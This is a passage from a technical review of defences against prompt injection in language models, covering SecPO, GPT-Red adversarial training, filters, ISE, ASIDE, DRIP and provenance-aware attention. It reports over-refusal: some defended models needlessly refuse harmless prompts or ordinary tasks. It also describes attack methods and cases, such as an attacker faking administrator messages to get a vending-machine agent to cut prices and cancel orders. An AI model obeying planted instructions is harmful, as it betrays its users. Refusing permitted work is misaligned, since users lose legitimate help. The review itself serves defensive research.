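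The other change is to the loss. In DPO, the shift $s(y)$ compares the model in training with a frozen, undefended copy, and both read the injected input. The frozen copy is a poor standard on that input, because it tends to obey the injection. An ideal defended model would answer an injected page exactly as the undefended model answers a clean one, and during training the clean page is available. SecPO therefore gives the frozen copy the clean page:

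$$s_{\text{SecPO}}(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

The rest of the loss stays the same. In the earlier ferry example, training had moved the log-probability of the summary to −38 and that of the hotel recommendation to −60. The DPO margin was then 3.2, which leaves the next push at about $\sigma(-3.2) \approx 0.04$ of its full strength. Suppose that on a clean ferry page the undefended model gives the summary −38 and the recommendation −90, since nothing on the page mentions the hotel. The SecPO margin is then

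$$0.1 \times \big[(-38 + 38) - (-60 + 90)\big] = -3,$$

and the push is still at $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$ of full strength. DPO eases off once the recommendation is much less likely than it used to be. SecPO keeps pushing hard until the recommendation is about as unlikely as it would be if nobody had planted the command.

Chen and colleagues describe DPO as anchoring the model to an insecure reference, but their own derivation shows that DPO and SecPO push the model in the same direction on any given example, differing only in strength. SecPO gives more weight to examples where the injection had most swayed the undefended model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same data with each loss, the average log-probability of the bad answer fell to about −400 under DPO and −700 under SecPO.

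They then tested each change separately on 1,024 examples. Two of the attacks were searches with up to 800 attempts per example. The third was a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack each target, with ten attempts per example.

| Target and attack | Meta-SecAlign recipe | With stronger training attacks | With the SecPO loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
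| Llama-3.1-8B, tree search | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained attacker | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tree search | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained attacker | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability barely changed. This is strong evidence that much of SecAlign's weakness came from its training recipe, since the data source, input format and models are the same throughout.

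The results carried over to agents, even though no training example involved using tools. On the 80 AgentDojo pairs, the search succeeded on 81.3% against undefended Qwen, 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version and 8.8% (seven pairs) against the SecPO version. With so few pairs, the true rate for SecPO could be from about 4% to 17%. Meta-SecAlign, the older recipe, stopped hardly any attacks but raised the attacker's average fees per successful attack from $0.88 to $5.92. SecPO raised them to $34.90.

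Against attackers who have the weights, the evidence is thinner and mixed. With the same adversarial training, replacing the DPO loss with SecPO lowered GCG's success rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the success rate of an attack that imitates the role tags rose from 9.7% to 10.6%. These figures compare only the two losses, so they don't show how much the stronger training attacks helped. SecPO's white-box tests also left out the attention-based search of Pandya and colleagues and any search that starts from copies of the model saved during training, so the low rates should be read with caution. Chen and colleagues exclude white-box attackers from the threat they defend against.

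### Practice against a learning opponent

OpenAI's IH-Challenge also addressed a different weakness in earlier training. A model may break a high-ranked rule simply because the rule is hard to follow, and penalising it then teaches it little about rank. This is another reason the tasks use simple rules. GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user in Tensor Trust rose from 0.76 to 0.91, one of the largest gains. OpenAI also reports improvement on two benchmarks for injections in tool output, but it gives no figures and describes one of the benchmarks as static. The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against the older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

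Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used tasks of this kind to train an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defending models that were trained at the same time. GPT-Red could change one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It earned a reward when the defender carried out the injected goal, while the defender earned one for resisting and finishing the user's task. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models.

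During training, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist that strategy, and the attacker then moved on to another. In a controlled comparison, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one, which again supports the view that weak opponents were part of the problem. One strategy that emerged late was to include a passage imitating the target's own reasoning, the kind of attack Ye and colleagues had used to study role confusion.

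GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent that sets prices and orders stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It faked signs that its messages came from a trusted administrator.

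OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with several whole datasets and all the tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. Grading errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of the tests.

Another exercise used scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people had attacked AI agents. GPT-Red could test drafts of its attacks in these scenarios, but it succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. After the team corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack written by the human competitors.

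The perfect score against human attacks is a static result, because the competitors wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't revise them against it. The figure below 4% comes from an adaptive attacker, but GPT-5.6 had been trained on that attacker's earlier attacks. An attacker whose attacks weren't used in training would be a harder test. GPT-5.6 Luna's 36% came from such an attacker, but Luna is only one version of GPT-5.6 and was tested on a different benchmark, so the gap between the two figures can't be attributed to the attacker alone.

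### The model and the filters around it

Many products add defences outside the model. They may screen incoming text with a separate detector, or repeat the user's request after each piece of untrusted text. A low attack success rate for a product can therefore come from these defences, the model, or both.

Filters on their own have done poorly against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker each detector's score as feedback, and the search got past three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Such filters also added little protection to a weak model. In figures that Chen and colleagues collected, the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro every time without a filter and 90% of the time when Google's Model Armor filter was screening the text. Some filters also raise many false alarms. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard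 flagged 89% of the harmless texts in their first test set.

Filters should help more against GCG's strings, because these are usually gibberish that a simple test for unlikely text can often catch. The white-box success rates may therefore overstate the danger to a product that runs such a test. The search and the trained attackers write ordinary sentences, which are much harder to screen out without also blocking harmless pages.

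OpenAI's figure of less than 4% for GPT-5.6 excludes any protection around the model, so it reflects the model's own resistance. The AgentDojo search succeeded on 11.3% of the pairs against GPT-5.5, but Chen and colleagues used that model through OpenAI's service and believe that several undisclosed defences contributed, so the model's own share of the result is unclear. Their own figure of 8.8% also includes some outside help, because the agent repeated the user's request after untrusted text. This probably explains very little of the result, since Nasr and colleagues had broken that defence more than 95% of the time when it was used alone.

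### How general the gains are

These results may mean that models are becoming steadily more robust. With the same search on AgentDojo, attackers succeeded on 86% of the pairs against GPT-5.2 and 11.3% against GPT-5.5. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 could reason before acting and GPT-5.2 could not, but reasoning doesn't guarantee safety. Attackers still succeeded on 75% of the pairs against GPT-5 Mini, which had the same reasoning setting as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had been training each model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, and the success rate of GPT-Red's attacks fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards.

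The improvement hasn't reached every developer's models. The search still succeeded on 90% of the pairs against Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low reasoning setting. Shilov and colleagues note that Claude and GPT models were much more robust than the leading open-weight models in the 2025 competition. In a separate test that used other AgentDojo tasks and different attacks and budgets, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in 14.3% of cases.

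Some of the progress may also come from models refusing more often. On a large benchmark of strong but fixed injections, Claude Opus 5.0 obeyed 2.2% of the injections and completed 58.2% of the users' tasks, while GPT-5.5 obeyed 20.8% and completed 71.2%. Claude also completed fewer tasks on a benchmark with no attacks, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of that shortfall to needless refusals. On the first benchmark, their SecPO model obeyed 7.6% of the injections and completed 74.5% of the tasks, so a low attack success rate doesn't have to come from refusing more.

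Training can protect against kinds of attack it didn't include. SecPO trained only on text, yet the defended Qwen model resisted every adaptive attack that hid its instructions in images, with up to 1,600 attempts per case. Against the Meta-SecAlign version, attacks succeeded in 77% to 100% of the same cases. SecPO also did better when the injection closely resembled the user's task. For example, the user wanted a patient diagnosed and the injection asked for a plausible wrong diagnosis. Attacks of this kind succeeded 12.3% of the time with SecPO, compared with 55.1% with Meta-SecAlign. A model couldn't resist them just by learning to spot changes of subject.

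The two searches used to test SecPO differ from the one used in its training, but in all three a language model rewrites injections and another scores them, so SecPO's resistance may partly reflect that similarity. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning is a better test, and it succeeded even less often. But a low success rate from such an attacker could mean either that the model has few weaknesses or that the attacker succeeded too rarely in training to learn anything. Shilov and colleagues saw signs of the second explanation with their own defence, where an attacker trained on a weaker model did better than one trained on the defended model. GPT-Red avoids this problem by improving alongside its targets, but outside researchers don't have a comparable attacker for testing GPT-5.6 or SecPO.

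An attacker trained on Luna itself succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-OSS-20B, so Luna's resistance extends beyond familiar attacks. But attackers trained on other models succeeded against Luna at most 6% of the time, so Luna still had weaknesses that they rarely found. Stronger training seems to leave fewer weaknesses and make them harder to find, but a determined attacker can still find some.

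The kind of attack that succeeds is also changing. Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that succeeded against their best model and found that many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked an agent to repair a software environment, and a project file contained the claim that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an extra program. The agent repaired the environment and also wrote and ran the program. On the larger benchmark, the model finished the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so the user might notice nothing wrong.

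An instruction file in a software project often contains steps that the agent needs to know about, so a model has to use the file as information without giving it authority. Under SecPO, the model has to learn this distinction from role tags alone. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their training with architectures that mark the source of the text more directly.

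## Marking the role in each token's embedding

Role tags describe a whole message with a few tokens, and attention heads have to carry that information to every word that follows. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that the signal is likely to fade over a long text, such as a novel to be summarised, and that an attacker who learns the tags can exploit them. But the application can always identify where a token came from. It fetched the ferry page itself, so it can identify every token of the page as tool output, including the hotel sentence.

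The application can pass that knowledge to the model directly. In the ASIDE software, the application supplies the conversation as a list of passages, each labelled as instruction or data. The software splits the passages into tokens and builds a second list with a 0 for each instruction token and a 1 for each data token. The model uses this second list to alter how each token enters the network. The hotel's owner writes the page but has no control over these numbers, so no wording can turn a 1 into a 0. StruQ, by contrast, puts its tags in the same stream as the text.

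The application has to label each piece of text correctly. This is easy when text arrives from a browser and much harder when a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, a case that Zverev and colleagues leave out of scope. Text can also lose its label when it is copied. If the assistant repeats the hotel sentence in its own notes, a scheme that gives the assistant's words a trusted role will mark the copy as trusted. The model also has to be fine-tuned to learn what the label means before the label has any effect.

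### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues wanted to replace the shortcuts they had found with a role signal that would reach every token, and they put it in the position numbers. In position-enhanced fine-tuning, the numbering jumps where the system text ends. If the last system token is at position $k$, the first user token gets the position

$$k + 1 + d$$

instead of $k+1$, and the rest of the user's message counts up from there. With the last system token at 8 and a gap $d$ of 512, the user's message starts at 521 instead of 9. Within each role the tokens keep their order and spacing, so the sentences should still read normally.

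The team tried gaps from 64 to 1,024 and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out harmless examples (512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma). The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted after training on the harmless data but before the team added role-swapped examples.

| Attack set | Llama, normal positions | Llama, with gap | Gemma, normal positions | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
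| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The one decline, on Gandalf Summarization, amounts to about six of 114 attacks. Ordinary performance barely changed. With a gap, Llama judged 96% to 97% of genuine password attempts correctly, compared with 98% without one. Models trained on role-swapped examples also resisted more attacks with the gap than without it, on all four sets, when general remarks came before the key instruction.

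However, better data increased resistance more than the gap did. Training on role-swapped examples alone had raised Llama's resistance to both kinds of Tensor Trust attack far above the figures in the table.

A position number is also a rather weak mark, because it doesn't identify a role by itself. Llama and Gemma use these numbers to compute the distance between two tokens, so the gap makes the system text seem at least $d$ tokens further from the user's text. A long web page can create distances just as large, so the signal should be clearest in short prompts like the ones in these tests. The attacks also came from collections that people had written in advance, so the results don't show how well the gap works against an attacker who optimises against it.

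### A learned vector for each role

BERT, an earlier language model, added a vector to each token to show which of two passages it belonged to. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) does the same for roles. Wu and colleagues give the model a small table $S$ with one row each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. A token $x$ with role $h$ then enters the network as

$$e(x,h) = E_{[I_x,\cdot]} + S_{[h,\cdot]}.$$

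The word "recommend" still has a single row in the main embedding matrix $E$, but the model now adds a different role vector to it depending on whether the word comes from the user or the ferry page. Fine-tuning trains the role vectors together with the model's other weights. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the table adds only 16,384 numbers to a model with billions of weights.

In the original experiments, ISE raised the average share of resisted injections by up to 15.75 percentage points on a benchmark based on StruQ. The gain was up to 18.68 points on a broader benchmark that included harmful requests and attempts to extract the system prompt.

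The first version of the paper, *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), also describes an adaptive test, in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote injections to make the model produce a certain word. With ordinary conversations as training data, ISE raised the share of attacks resisted from 39.9% to 57.2%. With data that emphasised following instructions, the share rose from 13.5% to 34.6%. When the data already followed OpenAI's instruction hierarchy recipe and included attacks, ISE raised the share only from 65.4% to 69.7%, so about 30% of attacks still succeeded against the best combination.

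Zverev and colleagues found much less benefit when they retrained ISE for comparison with ASIDE. Their baseline already had reserved tokens around each block of text and a prompt that explained which block was data, and they trained none of the models on attacks. On the version of the StruQ test with injections at both ends of the data, attacks succeeded against ISE 50.8% of the time on average across six models, compared with 45.0% for the baseline, although the paper's text describes a slight improvement.

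Their linear probes suggest one reason. They trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. In half the examples, they replaced the data with an instruction from elsewhere so that the probes couldn't rely on wording. With ISE, probe accuracy was 100% at the embedding but fell in later layers to roughly the level of the model without ISE.

ISE adds the same vector to every data token, so at the start the two roles differ only along one direction. A layer that doesn't use that direction, or adds something large along it, blurs the role for every token at once. Zverev and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but another of their measurements fits it. They compared the final token's activation in the ISE model and the baseline using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The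 similarity exceeded 0.9 by layer 9. An obvious remedy is to supply the role again at later layers, as *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes.

When a model also has role tags and preference training, the role vectors may matter mostly for deciding when to refuse. Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a hierarchy of five ranks, then repeated the training without ISE. The average share of conflicts that the model resolved correctly fell only from 71.9% to 67.7%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts with the same layout as the conflicts rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They suggest that without the vectors the model detects that tags enclose a passage but can't connect the passage to a rank, so it refuses almost anything with that structure.

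The average dropped only slightly, but on conflicts between a user and tool output, as in the ferry case, the model without ISE did worse than the original Llama. Refusal probably explains this as well, because the same model had the lowest rate of following the lower-ranked instruction. In the ferry case, it would tend to keep the hotel out of the summary by refusing to write the summary at all. The comparison covers one model and one training run per version, with no adaptive attacks.

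### Rotating the data

ASIDE changes the direction of each data token's embedding instead of adding something to it. An instruction token enters the network as its usual row $E_{[I_x,\cdot]}$, and the same token in data enters as $R(E_{[I_x,\cdot]})$, where $R$ is a fixed rotation. The rotation takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$R(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots) = (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots).$$

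Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the word "recommend" had the embedding $(a, b)$. The model would receive it as $(a, b)$ in the user's request and as $(-b, a)$ on the ferry page. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and their dot product is $a(-b) + b(a) = 0$, so they are at right angles. For example, $(3, 1)$ would become $(-1, 3)$ on the ferry page. Both have length $\sqrt{10}$, and their dot product is $-3 + 3 = 0$.

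Rotating the embeddings of all data tokens in the same way preserves the angles between them, so two words with similar embeddings as instructions remain equally similar as data. The model can therefore reuse much of what it learned in pre-training. Using a second embedding matrix for data instead would double the number of weights in the embedding layer and require a great deal of text with labelled roles.

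The rotation is also harder to remove than ISE's offset because the difference between the two versions of a token depends on the token. For $(3,1)$ it is $(-4,2)$, and for $(1,2)$ it is $(-3,-1)$, so a layer can't erase the role by ignoring one direction. A model could still learn to rotate data tokens back in its early layers. Zverev and colleagues checked for this on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the final token's similarity to the baseline started near 0, reached 0.8 at layer 8 and fell to about 0.7 by the last layer. The probe was 100% accurate at the embedding and remained more accurate than with ISE or the baseline in later layers.

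The choice of 90 degrees has some experimental support. Of eight angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees, it gave the best separation on Qwen3-8B.

### Separation and attack success

Zverev and colleagues took models that had only been pre-trained, then fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks with no attacks. They tested how well the models separate instructions from data on SEP, a set of 9,160 instruction-data pairs. The test adds an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part of the prompt or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the added instruction when it is in the instruction part but not when it is in the data.

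ASIDE raised the score on all six models, from a gain of 12.3 points on Llama 2 7B to 44.1 points on Mistral 7B. Some of the Mistral gain may come from the model following instructions less often wherever they appear, since the share of SEP instructions it carried out fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute that drop to a brittle measure, because the quality of the model's ordinary answers held steady.

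Attack success fell much more on some tests than on others. BIPIA-text hides instructions in material such as emails, web pages and tables. StruQ-OOD places injections at both ends of the data.

| Model | BIPIA-text, baseline | BIPIA-text, ASIDE | StruQ-OOD, baseline | StruQ-OOD, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 4.8% | 45.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% | 3.0% | 54.6% | 51.2% |
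| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 4.1% | 50.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 14.5% | 50.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% | 2.8% | 45.3% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% | 0.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |
| Average | 14.7% | 4.9% | 45.0% | 36.0% |

Nearly all of the fall in the StruQ-OOD average comes from Qwen3 and Mistral. The other four models averaged about 50% before and 49% after. Even Qwen3's gain is hard to estimate, because its baseline had a standard deviation of 17 points across three training runs.

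The researchers also tested user attacks on the system prompt, with the user's message marked as data. ASIDE lowered average attack success by about nine points on Tensor Trust and Gandalf and by 2.7 points on a third set. It made no difference on RuLES, which tests whether a model follows simple rules. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) notes that ISE did better than ASIDE against this kind of attack on Qwen3.

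A separate comparison on Qwen 2.5 7B also favoured ASIDE on security. In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), the model avoided carrying out the injection in 67.8% of 1,168 examples with no defence, 80.7% with ISE and 92.5% with ASIDE. The paper's fidelity score, which tracks the downsides of a defence, fell from 81.4% with no defence to 76.2% with ISE and 73.0% with ASIDE. *Semantic Overlays* points out, however, that ASIDE starts from a model without instruction tuning, so the fairest comparison is with a baseline that had the same training.

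Zverev and colleagues ran one experiment that isolates the rotation. They took a finished ASIDE model and 1,000 SEP examples with an instruction planted in the data, and gave the planted tokens their unrotated embeddings. The words, the weights and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The model carried out almost twice as many of the planted instructions. This is good causal evidence, which the probes alone couldn't provide, that the rotation itself protects the model.

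### A readable role and a respected role

If the model always treated marked tokens as data, it would have carried out almost none of the planted instructions while they were still rotated. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe can read each token's role with 100% accuracy at the first layer, as expected, since ASIDE writes the role there. Yet 47.3% of the StruQ-OOD attacks on the same model succeeded. Attacks in that set that fake the end of the user's task succeeded 84.1% of the time with ASIDE and 85.1% without it, even though ASIDE marked every token of the fake ending as data.

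The probe shows only that information about a token's role is present, and the model may not use it when choosing what to do. ASIDE's training data gave the model little practice at this. The data part of an ordinary task rarely contains a competing instruction, so a model can do well without learning to disobey one. Yu and colleagues had found a similar gap between having role information and using it in the earlier layers of unmodified models.

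The researchers trained a second classifier at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, halfway through the network, to detect text that functions as an instruction. In the baseline model, it wrongly flagged 12% of data tokens and 39% of the tokens in planted instructions. ASIDE reduced these figures to 5% and 15%. Even with ASIDE, the model's representation of text apparently depends on its content as well as its mark. The model could represent the hotel sentence on the ferry page as both data and a command, and the later layers would determine which prevails.

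Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on fixed sets of attacks, so nobody knows how well the mark would resist an optimised one. The rotation shouldn't hinder an attacker who has the weights, because gradients pass through it as easily as through ordinary embeddings. The attacker can't remove the mark but can search for words that succeed despite it. SecAlign's low attack success rates rose under a better search, so low rates on fixed attacks are a poor basis for calling ASIDE secure.

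### ASIDE on a model that uses tools

The original ASIDE experiments used single exchanges and no tools. Shilov and colleagues later adapted the method to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that could already call tools, as a comparison for their own attention-based defence. The results therefore come from a team with a competing method, but that team included three ASIDE authors and tried several combinations of training data, training method and rotated text before choosing one.

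The model also separated instructions from data better on SEP. It carried out 8.7% of the instructions planted in data, down from 71.3%, and still followed 89.6% of genuine instructions, down from 93.0%. On tests of other attacks, the success rate fell from 10.7% to 2.9% on Gandalf, but rule violations rose from 0.7% to 21.1% on RuLES.

With no attack present, the ASIDE model completed nine of 95 AgentDojo tasks, while the undefended model completed roughly two thirds. In 79 of the tasks, the ASIDE model never obtained any tool output. When asked to carry out the items on an online to-do list, for example, it generated a message saying it was fetching the list and then stopped. No injection succeeded on AgentDojo, but this offers little reassurance because the model could hardly act at all.

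The model also became less accurate on prompts with five worked examples, falling from 82.3% to 74.1% on MMLU and from 68.3% to 52.1% on MMLU-Pro. Its scores without examples stayed about the same. All the text in these tests was trusted, so the software rotated no embeddings. The loss must therefore come from fine-tuning's changes to the weights, and Shilov and colleagues suspect that the narrow, single-turn training data caused it.

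To control for the narrow training data, the team fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the same kind of data with the rotation switched off. That model completed 64.2% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 8.4% when the rotation was switched on. Narrow data therefore doesn't explain the loss of tool use, and learning to read rotated text seems to have caused it. The fault appeared even before any tool output arrived, when the prompt contained no rotated text, so it must come from the changed weights.

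The adapted model also interpreted the data poorly. In a test of summarising emails that contained injections, the share of acceptable summaries fell from 96.1% to 1.0%. In one email, the sender asked for a proposal for a series of marketing videos about property development. The model's summary described a request about property tax credits, mixed with scraps of the real email. A ferry assistant adapted this way would ignore the hotel sentence but might well invent the timetable.

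Models don't see rotated embeddings in pre-training, so they have to relearn how to read data. Zverev and colleagues' models learned this from a similar number of examples, but they started from pre-trained models and handled only short, single-turn tasks. Introducing the rotation earlier, or training on long conversations with tool calls, might avoid the damage, but neither team has tried either approach.

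## Carrying the role into every layer and into attention

ISE and ASIDE mark each token's role once, as the token enters the network. Dozens of layers then add to the token's vector, and nothing in the design ensures that they preserve the mark.

A role vector's share of a token's vector can shrink just because the rest of the vector grows. Before each layer, a step called normalisation rescales the token's vector to a standard size. If the role vector has length 1 and the rest of the token's vector has length 3, the role makes up roughly a third of the first layer's input after rescaling. If later layers build the rest up to length 60 without changing the role vector, its share drops to about a sixtieth. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, point out that fine-tuning can also enlarge the token embeddings, which shrinks the role's share before the first layer runs.

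A later layer can learn to give a faint direction a large weight, so fading is not certain, but there are signs that it happens. For example, probe accuracy drops in the ISE model's later layers. Kariyappa and Suh, in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, found that role vectors of a size that worked on Llama had too little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, apparently because Qwen's activations are much larger. Initialising the vectors at five times the size improved the defence.

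### A role vector at every layer

Their own design supplies the role again at each layer. Layer $j$ has a small table $S_j$ with one learned vector per role, and token $i$, whose role is $k_i$, enters the layer as

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i].$$

Llama-3.1-8B would add a data vector to the hotel sentence on the ferry page 33 times, once before each of the 32 layers and once more before it predicts the next word. The tables add about 400,000 numbers to the model, an increase of 0.005%. Earlier research made a similar change with information about word order, which the first models of this kind added only at the input and later ones supply inside every layer.

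Kariyappa and Suh trained three models against injections, once on example answers and once on preference pairs, and compared three ways of marking the role. Hand-written attacks succeeded too rarely to compare the designs, at most 1% of the time against any trained model, even those with only role tags. The table shows how often GCG, the standard white-box search, succeeded with 100 added tokens.

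| Model and training | Role tags | Role vector at input | Role vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, example answers | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference pairs | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, example answers | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference pairs | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, example answers | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference pairs | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

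Renewing the mark gave the lowest attack success rate in all six rows, between 1.4 and 9 times lower than the next best. The data and training were the same across each row, so the mark itself must have caused the difference.

However, the search ran for only 200 steps against the models trained on preference pairs and 50 against the others. SecAlign's low score on Mistral rose when Pandya and colleagues reran the test. The low figures in the last column may also rise on retesting, and Kariyappa and Suh say that stronger attacks might succeed.

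### Editing the page and protecting the request

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DRIP*, change the network in two places. The first is the embedding of each data token $e$, which becomes

$$e' = e + eA + b,$$

where training sets the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. With $A$ at zero, every data token gets the same offset, as in ISE. With $b$ at zero and a suitable $A$, the formula gives ASIDE's rotation. DRIP leaves both free, so the size of the edit can depend on the word. In the trained model, the largest edits fell near the start of the data and on phrases that tried to cancel the task, while most ordinary words barely moved.

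The other change gives the user's request a route to the output that the page can't touch. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, and the request comes before the page. The activation of the request's last token, $h_{\text{instr}}$, is therefore the same whatever the page contains. DRIP averages it with the activation $h_{\text{out}}$ that would normally determine the next word:

$$h' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{\text{out}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{\text{instr}}.$$

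The hotel's owner can influence only the first half. But $h_{\text{instr}}$ is the same at every step of the reply, so it always pushes towards the same words and can't produce a ferry timetable. The content of the summary still has to come from the half that depends on the page.

On 208 examples, GCG attacks on LLaMA-8B succeeded 98.1% of the time with no defence, 66.7% with SecAlign and 1.1% with DRIP. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 100%, 98.6% and 3.4%. Liu and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of DRIP at a time on LLaMA-8B. In the table, separation is the score on the SEP benchmark, and answer quality is how often a judging model preferred the answers to a reference model's.

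| Version | GCG success | Separation | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DRIP | 1.1% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| No protected route for the request | 62.8% | 84.9% | 83.0% |
| Planted instructions from a different dataset | 69.9% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| One shared offset instead of word-by-word edits | 0.0% | 90.1% | 76.7% |

The word-by-word edit preserves answer quality, but stopping the attacker's search took both the protected route and training examples in which the same instructions appear sometimes as the request and sometimes inside the data. Without such examples, the altered architecture did no better than SecAlign, presumably because the model had again learned to rely on a cue that stood in for the role.

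Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the averaging helps. If $W$ is the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for the next word, then halving the weight on $h_{\text{out}}$ halves the effect of any change the attacker makes to it, so the attacker must shift that activation twice as far to flip the model's choice. This holds only while $W$ stays fixed, and DRIP retrains $W$. Their separate proof that averaging needn't harm ordinary answers works by doubling $W$, which would exactly cancel the protection. Even at face value, a factor of two is a modest obstacle and hardly explains a fall from 62.8% to 1.1%. Some of that fall may be because the attack's search works poorly against the new route, and Liu and colleagues report no attack designed for it.

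The protection also depends on the order of the conversation. If the ferry user asks a second question, it comes after the page, so its last token can attend to the hotel sentence. Liu and colleagues tested only single exchanges and expect longer ones to need additional mechanisms. A planted question can also influence the response even when the model doesn't answer it. The model wrote a pun about sleep when the user asked for a pun and the data contained a hidden question about beds.

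### One attention bias for the whole network

Provenance-Aware Transformers, the design in *Origin Is All You Need*, act on attention itself. The application labels each token as coming from the operator, the assistant, the user or an untrusted source. A learned vector for the label joins the embedding, with an adjustable multiplier that can grow if normalisation starts to drown it out. The main defence is a term in the attention score. When token $i$ looks back at token $j$, a head normally computes the score from two vectors, the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$. The new score is

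$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i,r_j},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of those vectors and $B$ holds one number for each pair of labels. All layers and heads share its sixteen entries. Before training the model to resist injections, Zhang and colleagues set two of them to a large negative value: the one for the assistant reading untrusted text, and the one for the user's text reading it. The second blocks a detour, since a follow-up question could otherwise absorb the hotel sentence and pass it on to the reply.

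Two white-box attacks were each run for 2,000 search steps on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. A control model had the same training against injections but a standard architecture.

| Attack | No defence | Same training, standard architecture | Provenance-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Neural Exec | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

(For Neural Exec, the paper's text gives 47.8% and 0.9% for the first and last columns.) Training accounted for most of the drop in GCG's success rate, while the architecture clearly helped against Neural Exec. But both attacks were weak. Each looked for a single string that would work across many prompts, and succeeded only about half the time without a defence. Liu and colleagues ran a separate search for each prompt and succeeded 98% of the time against a similar undefended model.

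Setting $B$ to zero in the trained Llama model raised the success rate of fixed attacks from below 1% to between 68% and 90% on four test sets. On the original model, before any of this training, the rate was 17% to 32%. With the bias in place during training, the rest of the network evidently faced little pressure to learn resistance itself, and it became more vulnerable to these attacks than it had been before.

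The labels in the training data also mark the injection more precisely than any real application could. Only the planted passage has the untrusted label, while the surrounding context has the user label. An application can identify that the ferry page came from a browser, but not which sentence the hotel's owner added. If it labels the whole page as untrusted, the bias suppresses the timetable along with the owner's sentence, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design treats legitimate text this way. Their test of ordinary usefulness uses open-ended requests with no untrusted text, so it doesn't measure how much of such a page the model can still read.

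### A gate for each attention head

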